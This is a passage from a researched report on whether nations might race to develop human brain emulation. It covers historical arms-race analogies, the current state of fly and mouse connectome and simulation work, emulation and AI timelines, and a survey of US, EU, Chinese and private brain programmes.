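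### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Americans had no good way to count them, and politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap".

As late as June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, with more photographs from the new Corona satellites, a National Intelligence Estimate reduced this to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably four, and the United States was ahead.

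By then Kennedy had already sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate was only one cause. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, but the build-up went ahead with enthusiastic support from the Air Force. Still, Soviet secrecy had made the alarm possible, and that secrecy also turned out badly for Khrushchev. In October 1961, an American official announced that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and a year later Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference.

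A false alarm about emulation might last longer than one about missiles. Satellites could photograph launch sites, but photographs of a data centre and its power lines can't show what software is running inside. Bluffing would also be easier. To frighten its rivals, a government could train a language model on a famous scientist's papers and present it on television as an emulation. Specialists could expose the fraud only if the government let them question the model.

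The missile case may overstate the danger of secrecy for emulation in one respect. Because no one knows whether a human emulation will work at all, a government that hears nothing from a rival's laboratory could reasonably conclude that the laboratory has failed, and might relax. With intercontinental missiles, everybody knew the technology worked, and the only open question was how many the other side had.

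### The treaty nobody could check

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In April 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention alongside the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries. The treaty banned states from developing or stockpiling such weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

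The Soviet government cheated on a huge scale. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other civilian products as cover for weapons research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the fullest history, describes a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. Matthew Meselson and colleagues established the cause in *Science* in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

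Western governments had suspected a violation since the outbreak, but they learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A big scientific project had therefore kept its main secrets for about 15 years, which counts against the idea that a secret emulation project would soon leak. However, the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, since it could censor the press, stop its scientists from travelling and imprison anyone who talked. Its isolated biologists also started well behind their Western colleagues in genetics and found it hard to catch up. This fits Benson-Tilsen's argument fairly well, because the science suffered even though the programme stayed largely secret.

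Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave a reason for the cheating in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). His superiors told him that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, and he believed them until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. Alibek had an interest in looking sincere, but if his account is right, the lack of inspection was harmful not only because it hid the Soviet programme from the Americans but also because it kept the Soviets from learning that the American programme had ended.

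Of the four cases, this one is most like emulation in how easily forbidden work can pass for medicine. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, just as brain scanners can serve both medicine and emulation. The comparison is weaker for accidents and rewards. Escaped anthrax kills people nearby, whereas an emulation that goes wrong could suffer on a server without anyone outside noticing. Biological weapons gave the Soviet Union very little it could use, but a country that secretly ran a million emulated engineers would be tempted to use them for everything, and its rivals might eventually notice how fast its industry was improving.

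### An open project with a rival

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort by laboratories in several countries, started in 1990 and aimed to read the entire human DNA sequence by 2005. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed to put new stretches of sequence online, preferably within a day. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years and sell access to its data.

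The public project kept publishing daily and responded by setting earlier deadlines, first for a working draft by 2001 and then for one by the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

Openness put the public project at a disadvantage in the race, because Celera could download all of the project's data while keeping its own results private. Three of the project's leaders later argued that Celera's draft relied heavily on the public data, which Celera's scientists denied. But openness also helped later research and product development. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first, and kept under its control for up to two years, with genes that were public from the beginning. She found that Celera's control reduced later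 research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

The race affected the quality of the genome draft, even though the work was public. The draft covered about 90% of the part of the genome that the project was trying to read and had around 150,000 gaps. The laboratories spent three more years on it, and the version they described in 2004 had 341 gaps. The project had also meant to mix DNA from a number of anonymous donors, but about 70% of the draft came from one man. Openness let other scientists find and fill the gaps, but it didn't stop the project from rushing. In brain emulation, the equivalent of a rough draft might be a confused and frightened person, and it would be hard to justify leaving them in that state for three years while the errors were corrected.

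A more basic difference is that a human emulation could be worth a great deal to an army, while a DNA sequence is of little use in a war. The public genome laboratories could give their results away safely for that reason, and because both teams could finish without either being ruined. The genome case therefore best supports openness in the early stages of emulation, such as scanning methods and maps of animal brains, and is little evidence on whether to release a human emulation. Benson-Tilsen would object even at the early stages, and the genome case doesn't rebut his objection, since nobody had to worry about what a company might do with a partial DNA sequence.

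### Do arms races lead to war?

People who fear an emulation race often assume that arms races tend to end in war, a claim political scientists have debated for decades. Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965 and asked whether the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983, but he counted an arms race only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. He also combined some disputes that Wallace had counted separately.

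| | Disputes after an arms race | How many became wars | Other disputes | How many became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Arms races appear to be an almost reliable warning of war in Wallace's data. In Diehl's, the difference is modest and could be chance, and most of the wars followed no arms race. Much of the gap arises because Wallace split the two world wars into many pairs of enemies, counting a few large events repeatedly. Susan Sample, who reexamined the evidence in a series of papers from 1997, found that disputes were more likely to become wars after a mutual build-up, but that this pattern disappeared among major powers after 1945. Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason.

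Even a strong correlation between arms races and war wouldn't show that one causes the other. Countries that expect to fight each other buy weapons, so the same hostility could produce both the arms race and the war. Charles Glaser, in *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000), argues that building up is sometimes a country's best response to real danger, in which case the danger is to blame for any war that follows. He thinks an arms race makes war more likely mainly when a country arms more than its situation calls for. The supposed missile gap led to that kind of mistake, which contributed to the Cuban crisis, though the crisis ended without a war.

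These studies count soldiers, ships and budgets, and none of them includes a race to invent something. An older argument, from Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958), comes closest to a prediction about emulation. Huntington argued that competition over the quality of weapons is less dangerous than competition over their number. A new invention tends to make the old stockpiles matter less and gives the side that was behind another chance, while a race in numbers gets steadily more expensive and can leave one side clearly superior. He based this on a small number of cases, most of them from before the nuclear age. If he was right, the years of research before the first emulation may be less dangerous than the years after it, when both sides know how to make emulations and are competing over how many they can run.

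## Laboratory results and forecasts: how near human emulation is

Biologists have mapped the wiring of entire worm and fly nervous systems, but nobody has emulated either animal or mapped the whole brain of a mouse. Most of the research needed before the first successful emulation still lies ahead. If Huntington's argument applies to emulation, a race would be calmer during this research than after the first success.

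The table shows how far the work has got in five animals. Most of its figures come from the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Best recording of single neurons | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, several animals | About half the neurons | Crawl in a zigzag |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished in 2025 | About 80%, once a second | Hold position in moving water |
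| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Brain and nerve cord, both sexes | Upper third of the brain, about ten times a second | Feed, groom and turn |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, twice a second | Imitate small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Tiny regions in hospital patients | Test whether computers can handle the size |

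### Mapping a fly

In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of a female fly's brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The imaging took 13 months on seven electron microscopes. Software traced the cells and found 312 million sites where neurons receive signals, and correcting its mistakes took about 44 person-years. The finished map has 166,691 neurons. When it appeared in a journal in September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons and 39 person-years of corrections.

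These maps include nearly every neuron but not every connection. Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to corrected neurons for only 40% of connections, and Bates and colleagues could identify the cells at both ends for only 18%. The gaps may do little harm to a model of a typical fly, because connection strengths between matching cell types agreed well with earlier maps. They would matter more to anyone trying to copy one particular fly.

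Flies are also unusually alike. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of their male's neurons to a cell type in maps of other flies, so modellers can use data from one fly to fill gaps in another. That works less well for people. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a fly's behaviour depends mostly on inherited wiring, whereas learning shapes much of what a mammal's cortex does. An emulation of a person most needs to reproduce what that person has learned, and modellers can't get that from other people's brains.

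### A virtual fly that eats

Simulating a brain from a map of its neurons also requires rules for how the neurons behave. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues added about the simplest rules possible to the map of the female fly's brain. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs, which leaked away over time, and fired when the total passed a threshold. Mineault explains that every neuron had the same settings, and that the strength of a connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. This crude model still reproduced some of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits.

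In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, with Shiu on the team, attached the model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the first announcement, which put the model at more than 125,000 neurons. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, but its claims are much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, a few of its output neurons steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up on them, then walks on and eats.

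Software separate from the brain model moves the legs, and its makers trained it to imitate the gait of real flies. The brain model supplies simple commands such as "turn" or "go faster", and Eon Systems compares the neurons that carry them to a car's steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has about 1,300 neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord, and the virtual fly uses a handful. The team also set by hand how much a given neuron's firing should change the fly's speed or direction. What the virtual fly's eyes see has almost no effect on what it does. It can't yet flee from a looming shadow, although the brain model activates the right neurons when run without a body.

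So the demonstration supports the fairly narrow claim that wiring alone can connect a few tastes and touches to suitable responses. The walking is poor evidence of anything about the brain. Researchers at the University of Washington illustrated this in *The digital sphinx* by deliberately mismatching brain and body. They put a model of the nervous system of a worm, which has no legs, inside a virtual fly and trained artificial networks around it, by trial and reward, until the fly walked.

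The experiment has its own weaknesses. Reviewers noted that worms crawl by producing rhythms, which might have helped the fly walk, and one asked for a comparison with shuffled or random wiring. The experiment also wasn't a direct test of Eon's fly. The company had released no paper or code when it made its claim, so *The digital sphinx* had to use its own task and training method.

More demonstrations of this kind appeared in September 2026, when hobbyists used the new male map to build virtual flies that played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault wrote that nobody had uploaded a fly. He checked the demonstrations whose code he could find, and in most of them the wiring did not carry signals all the way from the senses to movement. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it had learned only one song.

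Such exaggerated coverage is mostly harmless, but it could affect how a race starts. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard tests for judging an emulation. In March, a government relying on headlines to follow a rival's project would have overestimated Eon's progress, and its scientists would have had no agreed way to correct the mistake.

### What the virtual fly can't learn

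The virtual fly can't form lasting memories, such as a real fly's memory of losing a fight, because the strengths of its connections never change. Eon Systems says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from the model.

The biggest gap between present models and anything a government would want is probably that the models don't learn. A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition describes their weights as frozen. It suggests that a human emulation with frozen weights might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too little time to break a code or plan a campaign.

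It is hard to measure how a brain circuit changes as it learns. Microscopes can follow some individual synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but the methods that map every connection in a circuit need dead tissue, so they show each circuit only once. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and preserve them at different moments. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many a modeller would need, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain. Small errors in an emulation's learning rules might impair it permanently, much as common sedatives temporarily impair people's ability to form memories.

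Models also lack data on what neurons do from moment to moment, and wiring data can't fully replace it. When one team stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes the small proteins that carry many of these signals.

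Another team left out the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly predictions improved with more data, the team estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from 8,400 worms. That is a lot of data for an animal with 300 neurons, though a model with more biology in it might need less.

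The most useful data would combine a recording of neural activity with a wiring map from the same animal. One group recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours while it responded to flashes and moving patterns, then scanned its brain. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the finished map in about a year. Modellers could then check whether the fish's wiring explains its recorded activity. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse and mapped the cubic millimetre of cortex around them. That volume holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain.

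### From 140,000 neurons to 86 billion

A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Correcting a map of the human brain by hand, at the rate Berg and colleagues managed, would take about 23 million person-years. At roughly $100 a neuron, the recent cost in zebrafish, the map would cost $8.6 trillion. But the cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold since the first worm map, when it was about $16,500 after adjusting for inflation. Another fall of that size would cut the cost of a human map to about $52 billion, and software that traces neurons is improving quickly.

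Scanning depends on brain volume, where the gap is wider, since a human brain is about 30 million times the size of a fly's. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one with present electron microscopes would take 190,000 years of machine time and cost around $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The memo suggests that if engineers can combine this method with faster optics, 16,000 microscopes might scan a human brain in a year for about $4 billion. Claude, an AI model, helped produce these estimates, which the memo's author calls rough.

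Money may therefore solve the mapping problem, but it's much less clear that it can solve the recording problem. No method has captured every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal. Light scatters in thick tissue, and electrodes detect only nearby cells. In people, doctors can record single neurons only during medical treatment and in tiny regions, while whole-brain scanners combine the signals of huge numbers of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. If the rules don't transfer from flies to people, there is no obvious alternative route to human emulation.

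Computers look closer to ready. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors at about 1/120 of natural speed. The run showed that the machines could handle a model of that size, but it did not show that the model resembled any actual person. Any hardware overhang would still be modest today. The 2026 memo forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations at about 20,000 chips each. That would be a large workforce, but far smaller than the billions of copies that Shulman imagined. The number would grow with every year that the neuroscience took.

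### Forecasts of emulation and forecasts of AI

Some forecasters have tried to predict the order in which technologies will arrive instead of the dates. At a 2011 workshop, a small group of participants gave neuromorphic AI an 85% chance of arriving before whole brain emulation. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, as they expected, but through machine learning on huge amounts of data, with little help from brain maps.

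Sandberg's 2014 model, which found that computing power was most often the last requirement to be met, also estimated when emulation would arrive. In each of its 100,000 randomly generated futures, serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years. A successful scan took about another decade, and the time needed for the neuroscience varied much more. Among the futures in which emulation arrived at all, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had emulation before 2040. With a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved to 2059 and the chance of emulation before 2040 rose to 10%.

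Sandberg said the predictions deserved "a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combined his own estimates. He also left out the possibility that brains can't be emulated at all. The model is now mainly of historical interest because it doesn't account for AI that does the neuroscience. If such AI arrives in the 2020s or 2030s, the model's later dates mean very little.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025 about when digital minds might exist. The survey defined a "digital mind" as a computer system with subjective experience and roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more, so an emulation could count, but so could a successor to today's chatbots. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of one existing by 2030, 50% by 2050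 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI built by machine learning.

In the same survey, 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Caviola and Saad warn that this may mostly reflect confidence that AGI is near. They also think they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. If so, the survey's dates are more likely to be too early than too late, which makes it even weaker evidence that emulation will come soon.

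Forecasters, meanwhile, now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The *Update* reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. *'I was seriously wrong'*, a Nextgov/FCW article from the same month, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

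These forecasts could easily be wrong by several years. But for emulation to arrive before AGI, they would probably have to be wrong by decades, or emulation would need a breakthrough that nothing in the fly or mouse work suggests. The 2026 memo, which forecast AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, also rated emulation very unlikely to arrive first.

### Three situations in which a race could happen

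Countries might race to develop emulation before general AI exists, after it exists and is doing the research, or during a halt to AI development. The evidence makes it more likely that emulation will arrive after general AI, but the motive to race is probably strongest during a halt.

In 2008, Hanson, Shulman and Miller debated a race to emulate human brains before general AI arrives, which now looks like the least likely kind of race. It would require AI progress to stall for a long time while neuroscience sped up. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. States might still compete for brain maps, a by-product of emulation research, to use in medicine or to give AI developers ideas.

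Once general AI exists, the work could go much faster. AI could correct the maps, design the experiments and write the models, but some steps would still take a fixed time, however good the planning. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. According to the 2026 memo, researchers would work out how neurons behave, test the result on a mouse and only then scan a person. By its estimate, the whole sequence would take about six months if everything works the first time and the project spends about $10 billion on equipment, though more than a year is more likely.

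Even that may be too quick, because the last test is slow. At five times human speed, the memo's upper limit, finding out how a year of experience changes an emulation would take two and a half months. If the emulation became paranoid, the team would have to fix the model and start again. A project in a hurry could skip this test more easily than any other, because an emulation that will go wrong next year may work well today.

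The country with the best AI would have a large advantage in such a race, so the AI race might decide who wins the emulation race before it begins. If a country that was behind tried to catch up by ordering 16,000 research microscopes, others would probably notice, because manufacturers make only a few hundred suitable ones a year.

It is also unclear why the leader would want an emulation. By the memo's calculation, the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A government would need a strong reason to give those up for a particular human mind. The best reason would be a belief that a copied general would stay loyal when the government's own AI might not. The memo questions whether emulations would be more trustworthy, because developers can inspect and test an AI more thoroughly than a copied brain. That doubt is reasonable, but officials who are used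 to judging people may not share it.

A halt to AI development would give countries more reason to pursue emulation. If governments agreed not to build more powerful AI but didn't restrict emulation, emulation would be a legal way to get more thinking done, and a country that feared its rivals were using this loophole would have reason to use it too. Emulations would still be expensive, but they would no longer have to compete with steadily improving AI. Any partial results from emulation research that helped AI developers would also make the halt harder to maintain.

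Whether such a race could finish depends on when the halt begins. Suppose a halt has the same risk h of collapsing each year. The chance that it survives T years is then

e^(−hT)

If AI can already do most of the neuroscience when the halt begins, and governments let it continue that work, emulation might take a year. A halt with a 10% yearly risk of collapse would have about a 90% chance of lasting that long. If the halt comes earlier and people have to do most of the work, emulation might take 20 years or more, and the same halt would have about a 14% chance of lasting 20 years. To have at least even odds of lasting 20 years, a halt would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 3.5% or less.

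A halt in the near future would probably fall between those cases. Researchers would keep tools that trace neurons far faster than people can, but they would still not know the rules by which a human brain learns. The memo gives about a 1% chance that governments agree on a halt and emulations turn out to be useful, a figure that comes from multiplying several guesses.

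## Government and company programmes: is anyone racing?

A race to emulate a human brain would probably leave four signs in public records: somebody would declare human emulation as the goal, budgets would rise because a rival's had risen, laboratories would hide results that neuroscientists normally publish, and armies or intelligence agencies would pay for the work. No single sign proves much, since armies also pay for artificial limbs and companies keep many things secret.

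The table applies these tests to three national or European programmes, a mouse project funded by American intelligence, and three private ventures.

| Programme | Aims to emulate a person? | Does spending follow a rival's? | Secret? | Military or intelligence money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative (US, from 2013) | No | No, it fell by half from 2023 to 2025 | No | Some |
| MICrONS (US, from 2016) | No, it sought better AI | No sign of it | No | Yes |
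| Human Brain Project (EU, 2013 to 2023) | At first, but no particular person | No sign of it | No | No |
| China Brain Project (approved 2016) | No, it seeks medicine and AI | Unclear | Budgets are hard to trace | Army links at one related institute |
| Eon Systems (start-up) | Yes | No sign of it | No, it has overstated its results | None known |
| Flourish (start-up) | No, it wants low-power AI | No sign of it | Not known | None known |
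| Stanford Digital Brain Project | No | No sign of it | Only the size of its budget | None known |

All four tests could miss a well-hidden programme, as they might have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. But a project to scan a human brain quickly would need thousands of specialised microscopes, and its scientists would have to stop publishing. No such build-up of microscopes or halt in publishing has been visible in the United States, Europe or China.

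### Who says they want to upload people

The European Union's Human Brain Project is the closest any government has come to paying for a human emulation. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, told an audience in Oxford in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In January 2013, the European Commission chose his proposal as one of two research programmes that were each supposed to cost about €1 billion over a decade. But the project aimed to model a typical human brain using data from many people and animals, so the model wouldn't have had any particular person's memories.

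The project fell short partly because the necessary measurements of neurons and their connections didn't exist, and a bigger computer couldn't supply them. In July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that called the plan too narrow and threatened a boycott. They were also angry that its leaders had cut much of the research on how people perceive, remember and reason. A mediation committee sided largely with the critics in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership. It then worked mainly on brain atlases, medical models and shared computing tools. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the project had cost about €600 million. When it ended that September, it had not produced the simulated human brain that Markram had promised. Officials who believed they were in a race would be very unlikely to have let it become a supplier of software for other laboratories.

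Among the seven programmes, only Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, openly wants to emulate people. It describes its mission as "emulating human-scale intelligence", and its advisers include Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. The company presents its work as a response to AI, not to a rival uploading project. A copy of its website is titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. According to The Decoder, in March 2026 the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human.

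Eon's known funding is tiny for such a plan. One of its investors, Untapped Ventures, announced a first funding round of $3.5 million. At the recent cost of about $100 a neuron, mapping alone would cost $7 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons, 2,000 times as much. Eon would need far cheaper methods, far richer backers or somebody else's map. It acknowledges that the fly depended directly on a public wiring map and on other groups' published models.

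The company publicises its work. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, reports that one of the company's co-founders posted a video of the fly and that the chief executive then seemed to confirm they had uploaded it. Millions of people saw the posts. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called the company's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. A start-up that needs investors has good reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a secret military project would want to understate it.

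In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which is much further from uploading than the name suggests. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the researchers intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes one scanner that resolves details of about a millimetre and another that tracks activity by the millisecond. Even a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons. The team hopes that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will infer finer detail than either scanner can resolve.

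Even if that hope proves right, the model will have learned from many people's scans to predict brain activity, without a map of anyone's synapses. It would be a simulation, as the 2008 Oxford roadmap uses the term. The team wants to use it to study brain disorders and promises to share its data and models with researchers worldwide, though it will control access to some of the data. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

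Uploading has attracted some interest in China too. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute. An online gaming pioneer and his wife founded the institute at the California Institute of Technology in 2016, and it now has laboratories at two Shanghai hospitals. The institute hopes one day to study everything from free will to uploads that would make people immortal, but for now it is developing brain implants. Because it is private, its work is little evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

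Scientists who take human brain emulation seriously don't usually describe it as a contest. The Allen Institute's *How Far Are We from Human Brain Simulation* (2026) suggests that such a simulation "might happen in our lifetime". Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* criticises the fact that emulation researchers are scattered among separate academic laboratories. A government racing to emulate the brain would have brought them together by now, or at least tried to hire them.

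### Competition to map brains

President Barack Obama announced the American BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, nine weeks after the EU chose Markram's project. American scientists had been planning a large brain-recording project since a workshop in 2011, so the idea predates the EU's decision, though the timing makes the announcement look like a reply. Kosal and Putney (2022), in *Neurotechnology and international security*, put the initiative's planned lifetime budget at $6 billion, against $1.2 billion for the European project and about $1 billion for China's. They note that all seven of the American initiative's main goals concern understanding the brain and treating its disorders.

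The later budgets of the US BRAIN Initiative are the best evidence against an arms race. Its annual budget fell from $680 million in fiscal year 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, as China's programme got going. If the United States were trying to outspend China on brain science, the budget should have grown. The whole drop came from a supplement whose yearly amounts Congress had set in a 2016 law, and Congress chose not to make up the difference.

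Recent mapping grants are modest as well. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, published in The Transmitter in October 2026, described plans to give more biologists access to mapping tools. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, wants to use the technology across biology. Sharing the tools among many laboratories suggests that the effort is not meant to keep a lead over competitors.

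Military money for neuroscience is easier to find. Under the White House's plan for the first year of the BRAIN Initiative, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would contribute about $50 million of roughly $110 million, more than any other agency. Much of DARPA's work was medical, including research on restoring memory in soldiers with brain injuries. Kosal and Putney cite estimates that American military funding for neuroscience as a whole totals hundreds of millions of dollars.

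The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, went further and commissioned a brain map. Its MICrONS project began in 2016 with about $100 million and produced the recordings and wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. IARPA wanted to learn how the cortex computes so that engineers could improve machine learning. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* mentions that civilian funders shared the cost. Stanford Medicine (2025) also lists IARPA, alongside European and German agencies, among the funders of a digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex. Andreas Tolias, who leads that work, expects researchers eventually to build twins of at least parts of the human brain.

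IARPA, a US intelligence agency, has already helped pay for a partial emulation of a mouse brain. It let the researchers publish the map and the recordings, which anyone can download, including people in China. IARPA evidently thought the data were worth having, but did not think a rival with the same data would be dangerous.

China has a serious brain-mapping effort. In May 2016, President Xi Jinping praised connectomics, the study of the brain's wiring, as a guide to treating brain disease and developing intelligent technology. Hannas and colleagues describe an institute in Suzhou that is building a detailed atlas of the mammalian brain, and a network of 39 research institutions, coordinated by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose subjects include whole-brain mapping. In July 2025, Chinese laboratories and foreign partners published a set of mapping papers, some on macaque monkeys, in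 *Cell* and related journals. Much of this work traces where neurons send their long fibres without recording every synapse, which is valuable for neuroscience but provides much less detail than an emulation would need.

The scientists involved don't behave much like members of rival camps. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research, a neighbour and competitor of the Beijing Academy, had Christof Koch of Seattle's Allen Institute on its advisory board when Hannas and colleagues wrote. Three Beijing universities had ties to a brain institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Such links would have made little sense in a secret race, though they may not survive worsening relations between the two governments.

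### Competition to build AI from brains

Chinese officials talk about getting ahead of other countries, and Chinese scientists want to copy the brain's methods, but their goal is AI rather than whole brain emulation. Hannas and Chang (2021) used Chinese documents to examine this work in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, published in a journal of the US National Defense University. They report that the government approved the 15-year China Brain Project in March 2016. Its planners call its structure "one body, two wings". The body is research on how the brain works, and the wings are treating brain disorders and developing technology that combines brain and machine intelligence.

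Hannas and Chang found about 30 Chinese institutes whose main work was brain-inspired AI, connectomics or brain-computer interfaces. They counted 27 uses of the word "brain" in the government's 2017 plan for AI. Of the Chinese AI scientists they surveyed, 74% thought that brain-inspired research would lead to general AI, as did 83% of those who specialised in it. But the specialists expected this to take more than ten years, and Hannas and Chang considered success within five years improbable.

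The 2017 plan also aims for a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The phrase reminded Hannas and Chang of scenarios in which a country uses an early lead in AI to improve its AI until nobody can catch up. They may be reading too much into it, since economists use the phrase about ordinary markets. Kosal and Putney quote an American national security commission that used the same words in 2021 about microelectronics, biotechnology and quantum computing.

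"Brain-inspired" is also a vague label. Hannas and colleagues distinguish research that runs accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes from research that merely uses successful algorithms and likens them to a brain. Some Chinese projects are brain-inspired only in the sense that all intelligence originally came from brains. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on their list of brain-inspired institutes, was best known in 2022 for Wudao 2.0, a large AI model they compare to OpenAI's GPT-3. Their study also groups brain-inspired AI, connectomics and whole brain emulation under one heading. A hasty reader could conclude that China had ten laboratories trying to upload people, which the study's descriptions do not support.

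Some of the work does resemble emulation. The Beijing Academy built the virtual worm that crawls in a zigzag, and Fudan University in Shanghai ran the 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons. Both groups published their methods in an international journal. The Fudan team adjusted its model to match brain scans of a living person, but this falls far short of copying that person's brain.

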